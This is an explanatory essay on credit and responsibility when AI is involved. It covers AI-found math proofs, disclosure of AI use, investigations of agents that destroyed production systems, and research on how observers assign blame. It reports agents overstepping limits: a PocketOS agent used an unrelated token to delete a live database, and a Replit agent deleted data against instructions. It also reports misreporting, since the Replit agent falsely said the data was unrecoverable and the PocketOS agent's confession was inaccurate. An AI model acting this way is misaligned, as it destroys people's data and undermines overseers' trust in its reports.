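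Roman Sauer, whose reaction also appears in Proofs and Prompts, found that the solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick of his, along with two papers that built on it. He was "stunned", but did not complain about credit. Wilton made a broader complaint about credit, that mathematicians had spent decades building up the list of open problems and had freely shared the reasoning from which the models learned. Citations can't do much about this, because they credit particular ideas rather than a whole community's work.

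OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, but it followed them only in part:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search for related earlier ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| State the time and cost of each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
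| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published totals, with about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own repository on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Fund work to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI stresses that it only gives advice and that each company is responsible for its own decisions. It had asked AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group's members therefore did not become answerable for the release when OpenAI consulted them, and OpenAI can't cite them as having approved it.

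### The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Unlike the OpenAI manuscripts, this proof had a human collaborator who could explain how he and the model had shared the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

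People often put their names on AI-written text without mentioning the AI (the AI ghostwriter effect), so Alpöge's openness about the AI's role is worth copying. He almost certainly didn't read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof, but he didn't need to, because a computer can check every line. Lean's community certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). However, Alpöge is responsible for his account of who contributed what, because a computer can't be held responsible for it.

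OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, released on 26 October, shows that a result can be correct and still be published without enough credit to earlier work. It establishes that a pure form of the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in the committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

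Lean had also checked this proof, but it checks only logic, so a proof with no citations can pass. Someone who knows the field therefore has to check the credit separately. An agent can search the literature for similar ideas, but a specialist is still better placed to judge which of them made the result possible.

### The trust penalty for disclosure

People who disclose that they used AI can lose trust. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that said nothing. These included professors, analysts, managers and investment funds. For example, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16 per cent less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI about 20 per cent less.

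Schilke and Reimann attribute this loss of trust to a sense that AI use is not a legitimate way to do the job. The loss remained when they changed the wording of the disclosure or made disclosure mandatory, but it was smaller among people who liked technology. Participants lost more trust when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

This gives people a reason to stay silent whenever exposure is unlikely. Suppose disclosure would lower a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure would lower it by 25. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, silence lowers trust by an average of 1.25 points, and the consultant does better by staying silent until the chance reaches 40 per cent. Silence also leaves others worse off. Seth's colleagues in the Lexos case, for example, might have checked his citations if he had mentioned using ChatGPT.

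Other experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the audience and the task. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people judged AI users less competent and less motivated. But managers who often used AI did not penalize job candidates for using it, and the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. The penalty may therefore fade as more people use AI at work.

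People may still accept content after learning that an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy. Labelling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference to how much they changed people's views. This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's findings, which concern trust in the person making the disclosure. Together, the studies suggest that a client might accept a report while trusting its author less.

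Toff and Simon, in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, found that people trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-produced, even though they did not judge the articles to be less accurate. Listing the sources behind each article largely removed the loss of trust. Analysts who disclose their use of AI would probably benefit in a similar way from explaining what supports their conclusions, though clients and employers may react differently from news readers.

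An employer can also directly reduce the incentive to hide AI use by requiring everyone to disclose it, checking a sample of disclosures against the agents' logs, and penalising concealment but not AI use itself. If managers mark people down for admitting that they used an agent, people will probably disclose less.

### Choosing a form of disclosure

| Form | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
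|---|---|---|
| General label, such as "Made with AI" | Warning a reader quickly | Whether AI fixed the spelling or did all the work, and who answers for it |
| Contribution statement | Telling a reader who did what and whom to ask | Proof that it is true |
| Machine-readable tag, such as a model's name in a file's metadata | Finding every affected document if a model turns out to be faulty | Most of what a human reader wants to know, and people can remove it |
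| Full log of instructions and actions | Reconstructing what happened after a failure | What the person understood, and it may be too long or confidential to publish |

These forms can be combined. Software teams can tag every change automatically, and Linux developers add a human sign-off that a tag cannot replace. For a report that people will act on, a contribution statement is the most useful of the four, supported by a log in case someone disputes it.

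Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense if the review is genuine, but it gives publishers a reason to call a quick glance a review.

Suppose an agent at the university has analysed why students abandon the online enrolment form. A weak disclosure would be "We used AI to help prepare this report, and a human reviewed it." A useful one might be:

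> An AI agent [model and version] analysed 8,200 online enrolments on 3 November 2026. It cleaned the data, wrote the code, made the charts and drafted sections 2 to 4. Priya Nair chose the question, defined when an enrolment counts as abandoned, and wrote the conclusions. She recalculated the overall abandonment rate from the original records, read the code that excludes records, and compared 50 of the 310 excluded records with her definition. She did not check the code for the charts. The idea of comparing phones with computers comes from the library's 2024 survey. Nair is responsible for the whole analysis, including the parts she did not check, and has kept the agent's instructions and log. Readers can send corrections to her.

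The sentence about the charts may seem unwise to include, but it helps readers see what to check before relying on one. Nair is still responsible if a chart is wrong, because she chose to publish it unchecked. If a decision depended on that chart, she should have checked it before publishing it.

Her manager can check the statement in a few minutes by asking to see the recalculated rate or the 50 records. If Nair cannot produce them, she has misreported her own work, even though she disclosed the agent's accurately.

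## Finding out who is at fault after an agent destroys something

A log like the one Nair keeps matters most when an agent has done serious damage. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and several companies may have helped make it possible. People often name a culprit within hours, usually the agent or the employee who started it, before anyone has established what happened.

### The order of inquiry

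An organisation is more likely to reach a fair answer if it leaves the question of fault until last:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Stop the agent, cancel the credentials it used, and copy its session before anyone types into it again. Copy its instructions, settings and model version too, along with the records of every system it reached, since some of these expire after a few months.
2. **Rebuild the sequence.** Put every command, approval and response in order of time, and compare the records of at least two systems where possible.
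3. **List every control that could have stopped the action or limited the damage**, including controls that nobody had built.
4. **Ask who was able to provide each control, and who was obliged to.** The obligation may come from a job, a contract, a public promise or the law.
5. **Only then speak of fault.** A party is at fault for a missing control if it could have provided the control at reasonable cost, had a duty to do so, and knew or should have known that it was needed.

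The fourth step includes two questions because their answers can differ. A hosting company may be able to delay every deletion by two days without having promised to, while a small firm may have promised its clients reliable backups without knowing how to make them.

Investigators who start by asking "who did it?" tend to stop at the last person who touched the system. Suppose three controls would each stop nine out of ten mistaken deletions. If they fail independently, only one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three. So when a mistaken deletion does get through, probably either some controls were missing or they shared a weakness.

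### Kiro and the AWS cost service

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, was interrupted for 13 hours.

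Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026 that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

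Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides apparently agree that there was an outage, but they disagree about which part of the company had it.

They also agree on much of the December case. Amazon doesn't deny that an AI tool was involved, only that this mattered, and both accounts describe an operator with a lot of access. At least three controls could have stopped the deletion:

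- **Narrower permissions.** Whoever managed access at AWS could have provided these. Engineers at large companies don't normally set their own permissions, so "user error" is an odd name for this part of the failure.
- **A second person's approval.** The Financial Times reported that AWS normally required this but did not require it of the engineers involved. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards, which only the company could do.
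- **Kiro's own request for authorisation.** The engineer may have approved the plan, or may have set Kiro to act without asking. The published accounts don't settle which. Someone who read "delete and recreate" and agreed to it made a different mistake from someone who never saw it.

Amazon argued that the same error could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo accepted this but replied that a person had not made this one. Amazon is right that the permission was dangerous whoever held it. But an engineer who can delete a live environment will rarely do so to fix a minor fault, so access that is safe enough for a person may be too broad for an agent.

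A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, much of the fault lies with whoever allowed engineers to run an agent on live systems without a second approval. The newspaper also reported that the company had a target of getting 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding every week. Managers who press staff to use a tool have a stronger duty to make it safe.

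### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

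The Financial Times also obtained a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's infrastructure. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. According to CNBC, he also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

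Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. A spokesperson told Fortune that the meeting was a "regular weekly operations meeting". It is unclear whether the approval rule ever took effect. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or an existing practice. However, Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening of the rules.

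In the one AI-related incident, an Amazon engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", but the advice was plainly part of it. Amazon is more convincing when it says that its systems let one team's error spread too far. Investigators would ask who maintained the wiki, who let the tool rely on it, and who could have contained the error. Senior approval would have helped only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date.

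Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or removing an awkward fact. Outsiders can't tell which, but Amazon's investigators could if the company kept both drafts and a note of who made the change and why.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that these companies relied on. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

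1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, and ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume.
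4. Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

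Crane blamed Railway and Cursor. He said Railway let a single command destroy live data, stored backups beside that data, and issued tokens that allowed any action. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop this one.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's system had treated the agent's command like any other with a valid token. Customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if they made it through Railway's website, but could not undo one made through the API (the channel for software). Abdelwahab also said that PocketOS could have chosen a token with narrower permissions, but conceded that Railway had not made that choice obvious.

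Cursor and Anthropic seem to have made no public statement. Tom's Hardware had seen none from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Readers who commented on the article were harder on PocketOS, asking why its agent could run a deletion command at all and why it was working so close to live data.

The controls were spread over four companies:

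| Control | Who could provide it | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping live credentials away from the agent | PocketOS | The token was in a file the agent could read |
| A token limited to changing domains | Railway | Tokens could cover less of an account, but apparently not a single type of action |
| Approval before a destructive command | Cursor, with PocketOS choosing the settings | It did not stop the command, and the reason is unclear |
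| A model that asks before deleting anything | Anthropic | The model did not ask |
| A delay before deletion | Railway | 48 hours on the website, none through the API |
| A recent backup stored elsewhere | PocketOS and Railway | PocketOS had none, but Railway kept offsite copies for disasters |

Crane wrote that two safeguards, Cursor's standing instructions to the agent and PocketOS's own project rules, had failed at the same time. They were closer to one control than to two, because both were text that the same model was supposed to follow, and a model that disregarded one could easily disregard the other.

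By 27 April Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the backups look unavailable, so Railway presumably used copies that still existed but were hidden from customers. The company also began applying the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

Railway seems most at fault for the missing delay. It already offered one on its website, and it knew that the API had none. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the API bypassed the safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The thread records no recovery. Railway later fixed the problem within days of a much more public complaint, so the fix was evidently practical.

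PocketOS shares the fault. Its customers depended on it to keep their records, and Railway states in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. If PocketOS had regularly stored a copy with another company, the deletion would have been only an inconvenience. Crane has a better excuse for the token, because he did not know how much it could do and Railway admits that the token's design was unclear.

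Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. If PocketOS had set the agent to run commands without approval, Cursor is at fault mainly for how it advertised its guardrails. If approval was required and the command ran without it, the product failed to block what it was supposed to block. The session log and settings would probably show which happened.

### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself.

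There is good reason to be cautious about an agent's own explanation of why it issued a destructive command. The language model writes the explanation after the event, largely from the text of the session, much as an outsider who had read the same text would. It may have no access to whatever led it to issue the command. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added two numbers. The model worked out a rough total and the exact last digit along separate paths, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

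How people question an agent also influences its answer. Someone who has just lost a database is likely to ask accusingly, and developers train chatbots to be agreeable. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes this point about the PocketOS agent, noting that agents run on the same fawning models as consumer chatbots.

Part of the confession seems to be wrong. The agent cited a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent had not broken the rule as written, though it had certainly violated its intent. An investigator who believed the confession might conclude that PocketOS had banned such deletions, and miss the more useful finding that the quoted rule didn't cover them.

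Investigators can still check parts of a confession against the log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. What the agent wrote before it sent the command is better evidence, because it did not yet know the outcome and nobody had accused it of anything, though its written reasoning can also be incomplete.

### Replit and a deleted television season

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an online programming service, deleted a live database while the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

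Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it held nearly every control, and Masad would have been unconvincing if he had blamed the user for working on live data. In the PocketOS case, each company could point to a control that another one held.

An incident from October 2026 suggests that the same mistakes continue. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* names the programme as The Challenge and reports that "hundreds of days" of work were lost. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also treats the deletion as reported rather than established.

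If the reports are accurate, the agent had access to something it should not have been able to destroy, and nobody had a usable copy elsewhere. Those were also two of the gaps at PocketOS. Railway's and Replit's improvements protect only their own customers. A single case can't show whether such deletions are becoming rarer, particularly since deletions that controls prevent rarely make the news.

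| | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 | The Challenge, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Deleted and recreated a live environment | Deleted the live database and its visible backups | Deleted a live database | Reportedly deleted a finished season |
| Permission | The engineer's, which was too broad | A token meant for web domains | Access to live data | Access to the production server |
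| Missing control | A second person's approval | A delay on deletion, and a recent backup elsewhere | Separation of test and live data | Limited access, and apparently a usable copy |
| Who blamed whom | Amazon blamed user error, and an employee called the outages foreseeable | The founder blamed Railway and Cursor, and Railway accepted part of the blame | The chief executive accepted fault | Press reports blamed the agent |
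| Who paid | Customers who lost the use of Cost Explorer | PocketOS and the rental companies, in lost time | Lemkin in lost time, and Replit through a refund | The makers of the show, in lost work and a postponed premiere |
| What changed | Mandatory peer review and staff training | A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Separate test and live databases | Not yet clear |

### Blameless post-mortems

Many software companies examine failures in a blameless post-mortem, a written review of what happened and what to change. They don't punish anyone for an honest mistake. The approach draws on safety work in fields such as aviation, and Etsy and Google helped popularise it among programmers. The main reason for it is practical. An engineer who expects to lose their job for giving an agent too much access will be vague about how it got that access, and a colleague may then repeat the mistake.

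Amazon has a similar practice called Correction of Error, in which staff review incidents together even if customers hardly noticed them. In a blameless review of the Kiro disruption, staff would ask why the engineer had such broad permissions and why nobody else had to approve the change. Yet Amazon publicly attributed the disruption to "user error", which implies that an unnamed engineer was at fault. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses the company of defending its AI tool at the expense of its engineers, after laying off thousands of people and pressing the rest to use AI. If that is right, the engineer was a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions made higher up.

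Some critics object that blameless reviews let decision-makers escape responsibility. If a review stops at "the permissions were too broad", it won't identify the manager who waived the second approval, or whoever set the target for using AI. It makes little sense to excuse managers who had weeks to consider their policy on the same grounds as an engineer who may have made a slip on a busy afternoon.

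Organisations can answer this objection without going back to punishing honest mistakes. They should still protect people who make such mistakes, but not people who ignore a known danger or hide a log. Reviewers can record every decision that removed or withheld a control, along with the role of the person who made it. They can then pass the record to someone with power over that role, such as the board, to decide on consequences separately.

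Managers may become as guarded as frightened engineers if they know that a board will read the review. Their caution does less harm when an agent is involved than in other reviews, because the logs record which commands ran even if nobody is candid. Investigators still depend on candour to learn why somebody gave the agent access.

A review is probably a formality if its only recommendation is that staff should take more care, or if its recommendations are assigned to no one and have no deadline. An organisation can check whether a review changed anything by repeating the agent's action six months later on a safe copy of the system, with the permissions an agent would have by then. If the deletion still goes through, whoever was supposed to add the missing control should explain why they haven't.

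## Judging whether blame has fallen on the right person

The engineer whom AWS blamed for "user error" may have been a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The idea is useful but easy to overuse, because the person closest to a failure sometimes deserves the blame.

### How blame reaches the nearest operator

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly take the blame when an automated system fails, but this protects the technology's reputation for working properly.

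Elish's first example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The accident began with a blocked pipe. Managers had also known about trouble with that pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

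In a headline less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the warning started again. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators listed several causes, including the design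 of the warnings and the pilots' training, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish's explanation of how the blame moves has four parts:

1. Designers automate the routine work and leave the emergencies to people, who get out of practice. Two of the three Air France pilots had done most of their flying in planes that they mainly monitored.
2. The rules on responsibility stay the same. US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.
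3. Regulators certify the autopilot separately from the pilot. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed.
4. News coverage settles on a culprit before investigators have finished.

The third part applies easily to AI agents. If an agent asks permission before a destructive command and someone clicks "yes", the agent has worked as designed. The company that sells it can then blame any damage on human error, even if the request was impossible to understand.

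Blame sometimes falls on the machine rather than the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

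Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often operators take the blame unfairly. The cases also differ in how much the operators could have done. The reactor operators acted on misleading information, whereas Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. An operator with limited control may still deserve some of the blame, and someone has to work out how much.

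### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might face charges.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and its reports are not admissible as evidence in civil suits for damages. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driver's distraction as the probable cause and lists failings by Uber, Arizona's transport department and Herzberg herself as contributing factors.

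The driver streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

Uber had made the driver's attention the last safeguard, and had weakened or neglected several others:

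- **The car's own brakes.** Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- **The software.** Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, it held back from braking for a second, and it would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid.
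- **The second person.** Until late 2017, two employees rode in each car. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more test cars.
- **The cameras.** Uber filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings.

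According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, called the Uber crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

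Elish's concept fits this difference well. The police looked first at the person in the car, and she was the only one whom the criminal courts punished. Uber's managers had months to consider their decisions, and its later changes suggest that better ones were available. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved the radar problem, restored the second employee and installed an alarm that sounded if a driver looked away for several seconds. (Uber's poor safety practices do not by themselves prove that the company committed a crime.)

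The driver's conduct fits this account less well. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. The driver had working controls, had trained for pedestrians who step into the road, and could have put the phone away.

Her best excuse is the research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and get worse as it fails less often. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. But that research is a much better excuse for someone who watches the road and misses something than for someone who starts watching a television show.

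The driver and Uber therefore both deserved blame, and blaming one does not make the other less at fault. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's brakes might well have done so too. The criminal process punished the driver, who was at fault, but not Uber, which had relied on her alone.

### Whom observers blame

Elish's account suggests that people tend to blame the nearest human. Experiments support this in some situations but not in others.

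Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 people, all about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. In one scenario, an internal audit found the team responsible for discriminatory lending. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale without knowing which one had made the mistake.

The human got roughly 7 to 14 more points when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when participants imagined themselves on the team. In the first study, they gave themselves 48 points of responsibility when teamed with an AI and 41 when teamed with a colleague, though they still gave the AI slightly more than half. The effect was about as large for a minor filing error as for falsifying clients' financial information.

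The researchers attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI, which could only work within limits set by others. In the one study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. The researchers found no support for the explanations that AI threatens people's self-worth or that people think it lacks a mind.

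The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Getting the same result four times makes a fluke less likely, but all four studies concerned bank loans. Participants also could not blame the bank or the company that made the AI. It is also not obvious that they were unfair to the human. An AI cannot answer for a mistake, so a person who works with one may have a greater duty to check the result.

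Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people often blame the AI more. Participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts, and rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. In one experiment, three groups read different versions of the story:

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
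| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The user who set only a goal received much less blame than the one who ordered the crime. The lighter blame is probably fair if that user had no reason to expect hacking. But it gives dishonest people an incentive to keep their instructions vague, since they may avoid both blame from others and their own guilt.

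People still judged humans more harshly than AI for the same decision. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else the story mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants judged the user less harshly, but not the AI. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Each version was shown to a separately recruited group, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Even so, readers of an incident report will probably blame the user more if it names only the user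 than if it also names the developer.

People can also blame a professional more for a mistake when an AI got the same case right. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan if an AI had spotted it than if the AI had missed it too. The jurors knew how the case had turned out, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI does not yet know which of them is right. Doctors who fear being sued may therefore defer to an AI even when their own judgement is better.

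Research on this subject began largely with self-driving cars. In 2020 Awad and colleagues studied cases where a person and an automated car shared the driving and hit a pedestrian. People put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but if both had, they blamed the car less than the person. Nguyen and colleagues report that other researchers found that people blamed automated drivers more. Attitudes may have changed since then, as far more people now use AI.

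### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court cannot order an AI to pay, so any fault jurors would like to assign to it has to go to someone else. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a preregistered experiment on where that fault goes. Each of 199 mock jurors read two of four scenarios and divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the provider (which the paper calls the deployer) and the AI itself.

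In one scenario, a restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbour, who owns an electronics shop. The restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website. The AI finds that the server is full and deletes old orders without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, and its owner loses $100,000. The shop owner had set up the server, had not labelled the files and had ignored advice to keep backups.

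About 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one of their scenarios. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

How much this matters to the victim depends on the law, which has several ways of turning fault into money. Suppose the loss is $100,000:

- **Comparative negligence** reduces the victim's compensation by their share of the fault. A victim who is 1 per cent at fault can recover $99,000.
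- **Contributory negligence** gives the victim nothing if they are at fault at all, so the same 1 per cent costs them the full $100,000.
- **Modified comparative negligence** is a compromise that cuts off compensation only at a higher threshold, often 50 or 51 per cent.

Separate rules determine how damages are split between defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so if one has no money, the victim bears that share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount owed from any defendant at fault.

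Three jurors show how much a small change can cost. All three were judging a scenario in which an AI leaked an author's unpublished novel, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. At first each of them put the fault at 10 per cent for the author, 40 for the provider, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. They then dealt with the AI's 15 per cent differently. The table applies comparative negligence to their answers:

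| New shares of fault (author, provider, user) | What the juror did | Author receives if both defendants can pay | Author receives under proportionate liability if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | Gave it all to the provider | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | Raised every share in proportion | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | Moved blame to the author and the user | $75,000 | $30,000 |

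Under contributory negligence, the author would get nothing in any of these cases.

The researchers measured the shift in two ways. The first assumes that the provider should take the AI's whole share, and by that measure blame moved to the user or the victim in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. The second assumes that every share should rise in proportion, and gives a figure of 27 per cent. The second is more cautious because it does not assume that an AI's fault belongs to its provider. The law often treats software as the instrument of whoever uses it, which would assign that fault to the user. The researchers also wrote two of the four scenarios so that the provider did not contribute to the harm, although most of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the other two.

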